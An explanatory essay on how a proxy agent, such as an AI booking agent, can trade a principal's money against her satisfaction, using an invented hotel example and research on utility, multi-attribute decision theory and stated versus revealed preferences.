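# How an agent acting for someone can weigh money against that person's satisfaction

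## What a proxy agent is and what it has to weigh

A proxy agent acts for another person, its principal, and tries to decide as that person would. It may be a human assistant or a computer program. When it buys, books or negotiates, it usually has to weigh how much of the principal's money it spends against how satisfied the principal will be with the result. Spending less often leaves the principal less satisfied, so the agent needs a way to compare the two. The problem involves both economics, which studies what people will pay for things, and psychology, which studies how much they enjoy them.

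Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room for one night. It finds three rooms and predicts how satisfied its principal would be with each. The example and its figures are made up for illustration.

| Hotel | Price | Expected satisfaction (of 10) | Step up from the hotel above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 6 | |
| B | $140 | 8 | $50 for 2 points |
| C | $240 | 9 | $100 for 1 point |

An agent that counts only money books A, even if the room scored 1 out of 10, while one that counts only satisfaction books C, even at $2,400. Many principals might pick B, but neither rule can produce that choice or help determine when it is right.

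The question has become practical because consumer agents now spend real money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that lets agents complete purchases with the user's approval. It is open at first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The user can reject a purchase she dislikes, but the agent still weighs the options and chooses which one to show her. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). A $200 cap would rule out hotel C, but the agent would still have to choose between A and B.

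### Utility and willingness to pay

Utility measures how much someone values an outcome. In the hotel case, the outcome includes both the night in the room and the money the principal has left, because she can spend it on something else she values.

Marginal utility is the extra utility that one more unit of something adds. The marginal utility of money normally falls as a person gets more of it, so the $50 between A and B matters less to a rich principal than to a poor one. Two people with the same taste in hotel rooms can therefore have good reason to book different rooms if one is richer than the other.

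A person's willingness to pay for something is the most money they would give up to get it. Suppose the principal would pay up to $70 for the step from A to B, and up to $60 for the further step from B to C. The first step costs $50 and the second costs $100, so only the first is worth taking, and the agent should book B. If she would pay only $40 for the first step and still $60 for the second, the agent should book room A. If she would pay $70 for the first and $120 for the second, it should book C. The agent can extend this reasoning to any number of options with a combined utility, a single score that counts both money and satisfaction, provided that it has the right figures.

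### What the satisfaction figure measures

The 8 out of 10 for hotel B could be a forecast of how the principal will feel during the night (felt satisfaction), the score she will give when a questionnaire arrives (a satisfaction rating), or how strongly she will lean towards the same hotel next time (decision utility). These three can differ for the same stay.

The standard source for the distinction is *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists used it to mean the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. *Back to Bentham?* calls the older notion experienced utility (here called felt satisfaction) and the newer one decision utility. Willingness to pay is an indirect measure of decision utility.

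One illustration is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock each time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An agent that learned his preferences only by watching him would conclude that either toaster will do.

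Economists had two reasons for leaving experience out: nobody can observe another person's feelings, and rational people will choose whatever they enjoy most, so their choices already show what they enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues dispute both. They argue that reports made during an experience are orderly enough to count as measurement, much as reports of loudness or warmth are. They dispute the second reason with experiments on people with normal memories.

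In one of these, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added some. Yet 69 percent of the 32 participants said they would rather repeat the longer one. Of the 21 whose pain clearly fell towards the end, 17 chose it. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people, 65 percent chose the longer trial.

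Kahneman and his colleagues explain this by saying that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give its length almost no weight. Colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital showed the same pattern. They reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the total amount of pain. That rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and at the end, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was milder than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure better.

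How far these findings apply to hotel bookings is uncertain. The episodes in the experiments were short, participants could do nothing but undergo them, and none mixed pleasant moments with unpleasant ones. A hotel stay lasts a whole evening, the guest can ask for another room, and a good bed may come with a noisy lift, so the correlations should not carry over unchanged. But the experiments show that a later rating can rise while the experience gets worse, and that people then act on the memory. An agent that takes its scores of 6, 8 and 9 from past guests' reviews is forecasting ratings, and it needs a further reason to believe that the nights themselves rank the same way.

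It is also debatable whether an agent should care about the principal's experience or her memory of it. On an airport stopover she presumably wants a decent night's sleep, whatever she remembers of it, but on a honeymoon the memory may be a large part of what she is paying for. Kahneman and his co-authors allow for this by applying their analysis only where a separate value judgement has already been made that experience is what matters.

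### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Even an agent that forecasts satisfaction well needs some basis for weighing money against comfort. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report partly funded by OpenAI, describes two models. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's own attitudes. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to deliver good outcomes, and its developers set or narrowly limit its attitudes accordingly. The report is about attitudes to risk, but the same choice between models arises when an agent has to decide how much a more comfortable night is worth.

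Which of the three hotels a proxy agent books depends on whom it acts for. It books B for the principal who would pay $70 for the first step up and $60 for the second, and A for a student who would pay $40 and $60 for the same steps.

An off-the-shelf tool applies the same standard to both of them. If the developers choose "the most satisfying room under $150", both get B. If they choose "the lowest price per satisfaction point", both get A, which costs $15 a point against $17.50 for B and nearly $27 for C. The second standard is a bad one, since it would also rank a $10 room with a score of 1 above all three hotels. Developers can make the tool less uniform by offering a menu. Clatterbuck and her co-authors take retirement funds as their model, where experts put together conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios, publish each one's returns and worst loss, and let the saver choose.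 A booking tool could similarly offer thrifty, standard and comfortable settings, each with its record of prices and guest scores.

There are designs in between as well. The Rethink Priorities report lists seven degrees of developer control, and several of them translate easily to hotels:

- An agent can follow its principal's own weighting within guardrails, so that it will not spend her rent on a suite.
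- It can start from a default weighting and adjust partway towards the principal as it learns about her.
- Its developers can fix different weightings for different settings, such as a work trip and a wedding anniversary.

The right model for an agent depends partly on its role. A representative obtains results for the principal, but other people also take its actions as standing for hers, so it should be somewhat faithful to how she would have acted. Clatterbuck and colleagues count attorneys and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. By that classification, a program that only books rooms is closer to a tool, while one that haggles with a landlord in the principal's name is closer to a representative.

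For money and comfort, though, representation is not the only reason to follow the principal. One can hold that a person's attitude to risk is only her strategy for getting what she values, and that an agent serves her well if it gets her those things by another strategy. It is hard to say the same about how much comfort she would give up to save $50, because that trade-off is part of what makes one outcome better for her than another. A tool that books B for the student has misjudged what benefits her, even if nobody takes its booking as an expression of her character.

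The best argument for a fixed standard is that users often know less than experts, so giving them more control can leave them worse off. Clatterbuck and her co-authors give the example of savers who always choose cautious investments and probably retire with much less than a mixed portfolio would have given them. In the hotel case, separating facts from weights removes much of this worry. The principal may not know that $90 rooms in this city face the motorway. The agent can tell her this, or lower its forecast for A, and still let her decide how much a quiet night is worth.

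A harder problem is the effort it takes to learn what the principal wants. In *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues observe that an agent needs an accurate model of its user's preferences, but that users are often unwilling or unable to spend time building one. They suggest that the agent should ask a question only when the answer is likely to improve the deal by enough to justify the bother of answering, and they see the clearest gains where an agent meets similar situations repeatedly. A long interview is worth the effort for someone who travels every week, but a sensible default may well be better for a single night in a city the principal will never visit again.

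### Which preferences the agent should follow

Suppose the developers do want a proxy agent, one that decides as its principal would. They then have to say which of her preferences it should follow, because "what she prefers" has more than one meaning. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Stated preferences** are those she reports, whether in answer to a question or in her instructions to the agent.
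- **Revealed preferences** are those that best explain what she actually does. They correspond to decision utility.
- **Deep preferences** are those that would best satisfy her deepest values and commitments.

If the principal has told the agent to keep the hotel cheap, but booked rooms at around $140 on her last six trips, her stated preference favours A and her revealed preference favours B. Her deep preference could favour either. She may be saving for a flat and regret each upgrade, in which case A serves her better. Or she may ask for cheap hotels out of habit, from years when she had less money, and would be glad on reflection to have slept well.

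The reason to take her at her word is that people do not always want an agent to repeat their own behaviour. She may have handed over the booking so that something more disciplined than herself would do it. But people's beliefs about their own preferences are unreliable, and what they say in hypothetical or artificial settings can be especially inaccurate. Baarslag and colleagues add that people often struggle to put their preferences into words, and that a preference can reverse when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. For example, Hotel B costs $50 more than the cheapest room and $100 less than the best one, and she may well answer differently depending on which comparison she is given.

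Past bookings avoid some of these problems but have others. A list of six rooms at $140 does not show what else was available, and on some of those nights there may have been nothing cheaper. Choices also reflect the kind of memory errors seen in the cold-water experiment. An agent that learned only from those participants' choices would have put most of them through the longer trial again.

Deep preferences look like the right target in principle, but they are the hardest to identify. Clatterbuck and her co-authors set them aside because they think that if these preferences differ from both what the principal says and what she does, developers would have to impose standards that the agent did not learn from her. The problem also goes beyond measurement, because once someone else decides what the principal really wants, the proxy agent becomes very like an off-the-shelf tool, even though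 it claims to speak for her.

That leaves what she says and what she has done before. For investments, Clatterbuck and her co-authors suggest using both, by watching what the user does and then asking her how satisfied she was with a trade, or which of two trades she thinks was better. Before it spends anything, the hotel agent can remind the principal that she asked for something cheap and usually pays about $140, tell her that B costs $50 more than A and should be noticeably more comfortable, and let her choose.

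## Putting money and satisfaction into one function

An agent can let its principal choose between two rooms, but it needs a formula to rank rooms if it has to book without asking her or pick three out of two hundred to show her. The usual formula assumes that she values money only for what it can buy later, so a room's price matters only because of what she will have to go without to pay it.

### From price to exchange rate

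Let x be the room, p its price and w the money the principal has before she pays. S(x) is her satisfaction with the room, in points, and V(w − p) is the value to her of the money she has left, in the same points. Her combined utility is

U = S(x) + V(w − p).

For a price that is small next to w, V is close to a straight line between w − p and w. Its slope there is V′(w), the marginal utility of money, so V(w − p) is roughly V(w) − V′(w)p. The term V(w) is the same for every room and cannot change the ranking. Dropping it leaves

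U ≈ S(x) − λp, where λ = V′(w).

λ is the exchange rate, the number of satisfaction points that one dollar is worth to her, and 1/λ is the price in dollars of one point.

In the invented hotel example, going from A to B adds 2 points and costs $50, which is worth it if she values a point at more than $25. Going from B to C adds 1 point and costs $100, which is worth it if she values a point at more than $100. The agent should therefore book A if a point is worth less than $25 to her, B if it is worth between $25 and $100, and C if it is worth more. The agent does not need to know exactly what a point is worth to her, since $30 and $90 lead to the same booking.

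The formula also explains why richer principals should often get more expensive rooms. Suppose, for illustration, that V(w) = 20 ln w, where ln is the natural logarithm. Then λ = 20/w, and a point is worth $50 to a principal with $1,000 and $200 to one with $4,000. The table gives the exact result for each principal, calculated without the straight-line approximation and with the constant V(w) left out.

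| Hotel | Satisfaction | Points lost by paying, with $1,000 | Total | Points lost by paying, with $4,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 0.46 | 5.54 |
| B | 8 | 3.02 | **4.98** | 0.71 | 7.29 |
| C | 9 | 5.49 | 3.51 | 1.24 | **7.76** |

The first principal gets B and the second gets C, although they like the rooms equally well. The shortcut works less well for people with little money. With the shortcut, the agent switches from A to B at $500 and from B to C at $2,000. With the exact function, it switches at about $615 and $2,190. Between $500 and $615, an agent using the shortcut therefore books a more expensive room than it should.

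The principal in the earlier example would pay up to $70 to move from A to B, which adds two points of satisfaction, and up to $60 to move from B to C, which adds one. That is $35 a point for the first step and $60 a point for the second, so no single λ fits both. A curved V makes the mismatch worse, because she has less money by the time she considers the second step. The solution is to let S differ from the questionnaire score. If going from 8 to 9 means more to her than going from 7 to 8, S should rise more steeply between 8 and 9.

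People can also differ in S when they have the same V. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, model an online shop that offers discounts so that customers will try products with few reviews. A customer's utility is the expected quality of the product plus the value to him of the discount, which is the same structure as here. They point out that a wealthy customer may value a discount less, and that a professional photographer will be less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for one. Wealth changes V, but the photographer's reason belongs in S, because he will use the camera every day. An agent that has worked out what a point is worth to its principal in hotels therefore cannot use the same figure for cameras. (Whether she has a stable exchange rate even for hotels is a separate question.)

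### When adding is legitimate

Adding S and V works only if a better room is worth the same number of points however much money the principal has left, which isn't always true. Suppose hotel C is a spa that charges extra for every treatment. With $500 left she would enjoy it, but with $50 left she would sit in her room. Her satisfaction therefore depends on how much money she has left, and a sum of separate terms for satisfaction and money can't express that.

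Decision analysts have worked out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them. The classic textbook is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), and an important early proof is in Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). With three or more goals, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines as the requirement that trade-offs among any subset of the goals not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose price, breakfast and location are three separate goals. If the principal would pay $20 for breakfast at an airport hotel but only $5 in a street full of cafés, her trade-off between price and breakfast depends on location, and the condition fails. The agent can avoid this problem by judging breakfast and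 location together in S(x), which is a function of the whole room. Then only the sum of S and V has to be justified.

With two goals, preferential independence is a weak requirement, because anyone who always prefers more satisfaction and a lower price meets it. *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)* (Dyer, 2016) therefore adds a further requirement, the Thomsen condition. In an invented example, the principal is indifferent between a room that scores 7 for $100 and one that scores 8 for $140, and also between a 6 for $140 and a 7 for $200. Under the Thomsen condition, she must then be indifferent between a 6 for $100 and an 8 for $200. The increase from $100 to $140 offsets the gain from 7 to 8, and the increase from $140 to $200 offsets the gain from 6 to 7, so the two increases together must offset the gain from 6 to 8.

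The condition has a geometrical meaning, and Debreu builds on Thomsen's result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. On a graph with price on one axis and satisfaction on the other, each curve connects outcomes that she likes equally. If a sum represents her preferences, stretching and squeezing the two axes can turn all of these curves into parallel straight lines, but this is impossible for the preferences of the guest at the spa.

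All of this applies when the agent knows how each option will turn out. When the outcomes are uncertain, adding separate values for money and satisfaction requires a stronger condition, called additive independence. Her preference between two gambles must depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes for each goal, taken separately. Two made-up gambles, each decided by a coin toss, illustrate this condition.

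- In one, she gets either a 9 for $90 or a 6 for $240.
- In the other, she gets either a 6 for $90 or a 9 for $240.

Both options give her an even chance of each price and an even chance of each score, so a sum must rate them equally. She may well prefer the second because it rules out paying the top price for the worst room. If so, her preferences under risk are not additive.

This matters less for hotels, because the agent normally knows the price before it books. It matters more when the agent hires a plumber who bills by the hour, because both the bill and the result are uncertain. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of notes from an engineering course, says that additive independence describes people reasonably well when there is little or no uncertainty, and that it can be used as a first approximation in complex problems.

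If the approximation is too rough, the agent can add an interaction term. Let s be satisfaction and v the money left, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U = as + bv + csv, with a + b + c = 1. When c is zero, this is the plain sum. A principal who prefers the second pair of outcomes has a + b greater than 1, so her c is negative. Analysts call this form multiplicative because, with a suitable constant, it can be rewritten as a product. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions that justify either this form or the plain sum. Each condition concerns either a trade-off between two goals or a gamble over one goal, so we can reasonably expect a person to judge whether it holds for her.

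This flexibility requires the agent to estimate another constant, and the form can behave oddly outside the range where the agent estimated it. With U = s + v − 0.1sv, for example, a more satisfying room lowers U once v passes 10. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves more generally that if utility has no upper or lower bound, either the additive form holds or preferences over some goal reverse somewhere. An agent that fitted its interaction term to weekend trips therefore should not use that term when buying a house.

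### Ratings that already include the price

Even where adding is legitimate, the agent can put the wrong number into S. Guests often fill in the questionnaire after paying, and the bill may affect their answers. If it does, the formula counts the price twice, once in the rating and once through λ.

This can change which room the agent books. Suppose that 6, 8 and 9 are still the guests' satisfaction with the rooms themselves, but that guests expected to pay about $90 and take off one point for every $100 above that. Their ratings will be 6 for A, 7.5 for B and 7.5 for C. A principal who values a point of satisfaction with the room at $120 should get C. But an agent that subtracts the price from these ratings, at $120 a point, scores B at 6.3 and C at 5.5, so it books B. In effect, it has valued a point at about $55. It would also never book C for anyone, however rich, because C has the same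 rating as B and costs more.

Thaler's *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985) helps to explain why ratings might behave like this. It separates two things a buyer gets from a purchase. Acquisition utility depends on the value of the good compared with the price paid. Transaction utility depends on how good the deal seems. Martin, in a summary of the paper, describes it as a comparison of the price p with a reference or fair price p*. Two guests who slept equally well and paid the same $140 may therefore give different ratings if one expected to pay $100 and the other $200.

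Arguably, the pleasure of a bargain is real and the agent should count it. *A Model of Mental Accounting and Reference Price Adaptation* treats the comparison between the reference price and the price paid as a source of enjoyment in its own right. If the principal enjoys bargains, the agent can give that enjoyment its own term, based on the price she expected rather than on other guests' bargains, which are a poor guide to it. But counting it at all is risky, because a seller can create the feeling by advertising a high "original" price. Huang (2018) cites studies in which such comparisons distorted what people bought, and asks whether the distortion can cost them real money. An agent that gives full credit for the feeling of a discount could overpay in the same way.

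Leaving out the λp term is not a good fix either, because the guests' deductions reflect their own wealth and expectations, which may be quite different from the principal's. It is better to ask guests separate questions about the room and about value for money, and to use only the answer about the room for S.

### Weights and ranges

Agents can also get the exchange rate wrong when they ask the principal how important each goal is. Suppose she says that money and satisfaction matter equally. The agent scores each goal from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best on offer) and gives both a weight of one half. Hotel A, the cheapest and least satisfying, scores 0.5, as does Hotel C, the most expensive and most satisfying. Hotel B scores 0.67 on both goals and therefore 0.67 overall, so the agent books it. The agent has treated the $150 price range as equal to the 3-point satisfaction range, which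 implies a rate of $50 a point that the principal never gave.

Adding a fourth invented hotel that costs $840 and also scores 9 changes the agent's choice. Nobody should book the new hotel, since C is just as good for $600 less. But it widens the price range to $750, which the agent now treats as equal to 3 points, so the value it puts on each point rises to $250. B's combined score is now 0.8 and C's is 0.9, so the agent books C and the principal pays $100 more than B would have cost.

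Swing weighting avoids this by asking about specific changes instead of importance in general. The agent asks the principal to imagine the worst combination, a room that scores 6 and costs $240. It then asks whether she would rather lower the price to $90 or raise the score to 9, and how much the other change is worth by comparison. Suppose she chooses the lower price and says the higher score is worth 60 percent as much. Three points are then worth 60 percent of the $150 saving, or $90, so each point is worth $30 and the agent books B.

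When the $840 hotel appears, the agent must either ask her the question again with the new price range or rescale her earlier answer. Raising the score from 6 to 9 is still worth $90 to her, so the exchange rate stays at $30 per point. The weights change because $90 is now only 12 percent of the price range.

Some automated negotiators deal with part of this problem. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, built an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its own utility and the total welfare of everyone at the table. They divide total welfare by the number of negotiators so that both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, welfare among three negotiators could reach 3, and equal weights would favour it. Even on a common scale, one quantity can vary more than the other across the possible deals. If every deal the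 others might accept scores between 0.6 and 0.7 for group welfare but anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 for the agent's own utility, then under equal weights its own utility would decide most outcomes.

Engineers often skip such questions and tune the weights by hand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this usually works in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The designer chooses some weights, trains the program, then adjusts the weights and retrains it until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this tests only a few of the possible weightings, so the result may be far from the best available, and that it leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that the people affected should decide. They cite two studies of a controller for a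 wet clutch, which had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The original study got acceptable results with a single hand-made reward. A later one compared several ways of combining the two goals and found some better solutions.

Weights can be hard to tune because the agent's choices do not change in proportion to them. In the hotel example, doubling the value of a point from $30 to $60 changes nothing, while doubling it again to $120 switches the agent's choice from B to C. A combined score also explains the choice poorly. The principal learns very little from "C is 0.4 points worse overall", but she can see the trade she is being asked to make in "C costs $100 more and should be one point better". The agent should therefore keep its forecasts of price and satisfaction separate and combine them only when it ranks the rooms.

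### What fixed weights cannot select

Even when the weights properly account for the ranges, a weighted sum will never make some reasonable choices. For example, three options might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two goals. If the first goal has weight q and the second has 1 − q, the options are worth q, 1 − q and 0.45. Either q or 1 − q is always at least 0.5, so the balanced option never wins, even though it scores higher than each of the others on one goal.

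Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mining company choosing which of three sites to mine. Two sites each have a different mineral, and the third has some of both. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. If that site has less in total, no weights on the two minerals will select it. Roijers and colleagues distinguish the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other option beats or equals on all goals, from the smaller set of options that some weights would select. The mixed site is on the front but outside the smaller set.

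The same thing can happen with hotels. Suppose B is full and the only other room costs $165 and scores 7.2. It beats A only if a point is worth more than $62.50, and it beats C only if a point is worth less than about $42, so no exchange rate would select it. But a principal who sleeps badly in a room that scores below 7, and gains little from a higher score, might sensibly want it.

The problem arises because each goal's value is linear, not because the values are added. If each goal has diminishing value, so that a score of s is worth √s, the balanced option in the first example is worth 1.34 and the extremes are worth 1 each. The formula U = S(x) + V(w − p) allows for this if S can be curved. V adds little curvature for a small purchase because it is nearly linear over such a small change in w − p.

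Repetition can also change the answer. Someone who faces the three abstract options many times can take (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, and average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both goals. Whether that average helps her depends on whether she needs each outcome to be good. A frequent traveller might accept a mixture of good and bad nights, but someone booking a honeymoon would not. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can be late on some days if he is early on others. The other pays a fine whenever he is late, so he needs to be on time for every journey. For the first, the agent should average the outcomes and then apply the utility function (the "scalarised expected returns" criterion). For the second, it should apply the utility function to each outcome and then average ("expected scalarised returns"). The two methods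 always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, but they can lead to very different plans when it is curved.

Curved functions also make plans harder to compute. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into the reward for the next step and the value of everything after it. Roijers and colleagues show that this split fails when the utility function is not linear, because the value of a step then depends on what came before.

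Suppose the principal with $1,000 makes four overnight stops, each with the same three invented hotels, and V = 20 ln w applies to what she has left at the end. With a fixed price of $50 a point, the agent books B every night. With the exact function, the best plan is three nights in B and one in A, because by then spending another $50 would lower V by more than the 2 points it buys. Hayes and colleagues describe handling this by including the running totals in the information the agent uses for its next decision. For money, the agent only has to keep track of what she has already spent.

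*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping rewards separate from the user's utility even when there is only one goal, partly because this makes it easier to build agents that account for risk. In the hotel case, the dollars would be the reward, and V would describe what they are worth to her.

### Caps, minimum levels and priorities

Many people would rather give an agent a rule than an exchange rate. The most familiar rule is a budget cap, under which the agent books the most satisfying room that costs no more than a set amount. A cap is easy to state and check, and it limits the loss if the agent badly overestimates how satisfying a room will be. But it gives the agent no reason to save money below the cap, so with a cap of $150, the student who would rather have A still gets B. The cap is also rigid, so with a limit of $239, the agent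 rejects C for being one dollar over.

A cap on total spending is more flexible than a cap on each purchase. Suppose an agent has $1,900 to book ten nights, with the same three hotels available each night. With a limit of $190 a night, the agent books B every time, for 80 points in total and $500 unspent. If it can pool the money, it books five nights in B and five in C, for 85 points. This plan also maximises a weighted sum that values a point at exactly $100, but B and C then tie, so the budget determines how many nights go to each. Han and colleagues use this connection in their discount model, which can maximise either reward minus λ times cost or reward within a budget. They solve the budget version by finding a λ that keeps expected spending within the limit.

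A budget implicitly sets an exchange rate between money and satisfaction, and the principal may not agree with it. If a point of satisfaction is worth $40 to her, she would rather spend ten nights in B and keep the $500.

With a minimum satisfaction level, the agent instead books the cheapest room that scores at least, say, 7, which is B. This rule suits a principal who only needs a decent night's sleep, but the agent will pay any price to reach the minimum and nothing extra to exceed it. If A scored 6.9, C were full and B cost $1,400, it would still book B. The scores are forecasts, so A's shortfall of a tenth of a point may be noise.

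Under strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, the agent maximises one goal and uses the other only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. If satisfaction comes first, the agent books C whatever it costs. When satisfaction scores are precise enough, ties almost never occur, so price almost never affects the choice.

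No ordinary utility function can represent strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously. To rank the prices within each level of satisfaction, it would need a separate stretch of utility numbers for every level, and the number line cannot fit that many. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that for tasks such as following Asimov's three laws of robotics, some of which take absolute precedence over others, there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a lesser goal first. The paper instead gives algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the next. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which preferences require an ordered list of utilities instead of a single number. It also shows that one fixed policy can then be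 best from every starting point, which is not guaranteed for problems with constraints such as a budget.

This matters less for a booking agent, because scores and prices come in steps. If scores go up in tenths and no room costs more than $10,000, valuing a point at over $100,000 has the same effect as putting satisfaction first. Strict priority between money and comfort therefore amounts to an extreme exchange rate that hardly anyone has. Strict priority makes more sense for needs that money cannot make up for, such as step-free access for a principal who uses a wheelchair.

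Designers sometimes add slack to a priority rule, which lets the agent give up a little of the main goal to gain on the other. If satisfaction comes first and the slack is one point, the agent accepts any room within a point of C and books the cheapest, B. That looks sensible here, but the agent would also book B if it were only one dollar cheaper than C, so it still needs to know how much money a point of satisfaction is worth.

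Another softer version sets a threshold for the main goal, which stops counting once it reaches that level. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for learning such rules were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the task's goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm that they say could solve these problems.

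A hand-made priority rule can easily go wrong. For example, *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to produce scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets on the whole list. This rule is meant to stop secondary goals from diluting the primary ones. But if each item counts as 0 or 1, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7, while an idea that meets all nine earns only 5. The rule therefore violates what Roijers and colleagues treat as a minimal requirement, that improving on one goal without losing on another should never lower the total.

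An agent that books hotels should work better if it uses these rules alongside an exchange rate rather than in place of one. It can first remove rooms that fail an absolute need, such as step-free access, and then rank the rest by S(x) − λp. It can also apply a cap high enough to take effect only when something has gone wrong, such as a mistyped price or an absurdly high forecast.

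## How stable people's exchange rates between money and satisfaction are

An agent that ranks rooms by S(x) − λp assumes that its principal has an exchange rate, λ, between money and satisfaction. But the rate it infers can change with the question it asks, and with whether it looks at her forecasts, ratings or choices. Some philosophers also argue that certain trade-offs between money and other goods have no exchange rate.

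Some instability is harmless, since hotel B is the right booking at any rate between $25 and $100 a point. But an estimate that varies between $20 and $120 could justify booking any of the three rooms.

### Higher salaries and lower satisfaction

Money and satisfaction can move in opposite directions even when people choose for themselves. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), followed students at 11 colleges and universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. In November 2001, 548 students rated themselves on 11 statements, such as that they often check other radio stations even when they quite like what is playing. High scorers are "maximisers", who look for the best option, while low scorers are "satisficers", who stop at one that is good enough. The students answered further surveys in February and May.

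When the researchers divided the students at the median score, the maximisers had accepted jobs paying $44,515 on average, 20 percent more than the satisficers' $37,085. But the maximisers were less satisfied with their jobs, rating their satisfaction at 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.58 for the satisficers. The maximisers also felt worse in all three surveys on a measure that covered stress, worry and tiredness.

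With maximising and the students' backgrounds held constant, students with higher salaries were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was not statistically significant. This gives no reason to conclude that the extra $7,430 lowered the maximisers' satisfaction by half a point. The dissatisfied students tended to fantasise about jobs they were not pursuing and to wish they had pursued more options. Once Iyengar and her co-authors controlled for those two habits, maximising no longer significantly predicted satisfaction. How the students searched therefore seems to matter more than what they were paid.

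The evidence is limited. Judging by the regressions, the results on salary and satisfaction rest on only about 125 students. The study did not assign students to maximise, so some unmeasured trait could explain both the pay and the unhappiness, although the pattern remained after controlling for grades, university rank and initial mood. The students also gave their ratings before starting work, so they were rating a job offer.

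In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people about their job offer negotiations and again a year later. They compared the economic outcome of the negotiation with its "subjective value". *Job Offer Negotiations*, by Chapman, Corner and Miles, gives a fair process and the chance to save face as examples of subjective value. People who got more subjective value were more satisfied with their job and their pay a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic outcome had no apparent effect on any of the three.

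A questionnaire about a job does not measure what the salary buys at home, so this result does not justify an agent giving up almost any amount of salary for a pleasant negotiation. In the formula U = S(x) + V(w − p), job satisfaction belongs in S and the worth of the money belongs in V, so a weak link between salary and S reveals very little about λ. Subjective value and job satisfaction are also both self-reports, and a cheerful person may score high on each. Subjective value is not fully separate from money either. The inventory that Curhan and Elfenbein developed with Xu to measure it includes feelings about the tangible result, such as having won a large share, according to the Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Satisfaction*.

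### Choosing against one's own forecast

A principal may also choose the option that she expects to make her less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows about 6 hours. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

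| Respondents | Same job on both questions | Happier with more sleep, but would choose the money | Happier with the money, but would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

The student figures exclude those who expected no difference in happiness. Across all scenarios, respondents' choices matched their forecasts 83 percent of the time. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time, a shorter commute or a visit to family, respondents favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their well-being. To check the method, the researchers also had students choose between an apple and an orange. Only 5 percent of those answers conflicted, and the conflicts did not clearly lean either way.

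This matters because an agent could estimate λ from either kind of answer. Suppose the principal expects to be happier overall in hotel C, even after paying for it, but would book B. Her forecast implies that a point is worth more than $100 to her, while her booking implies that it is worth less.

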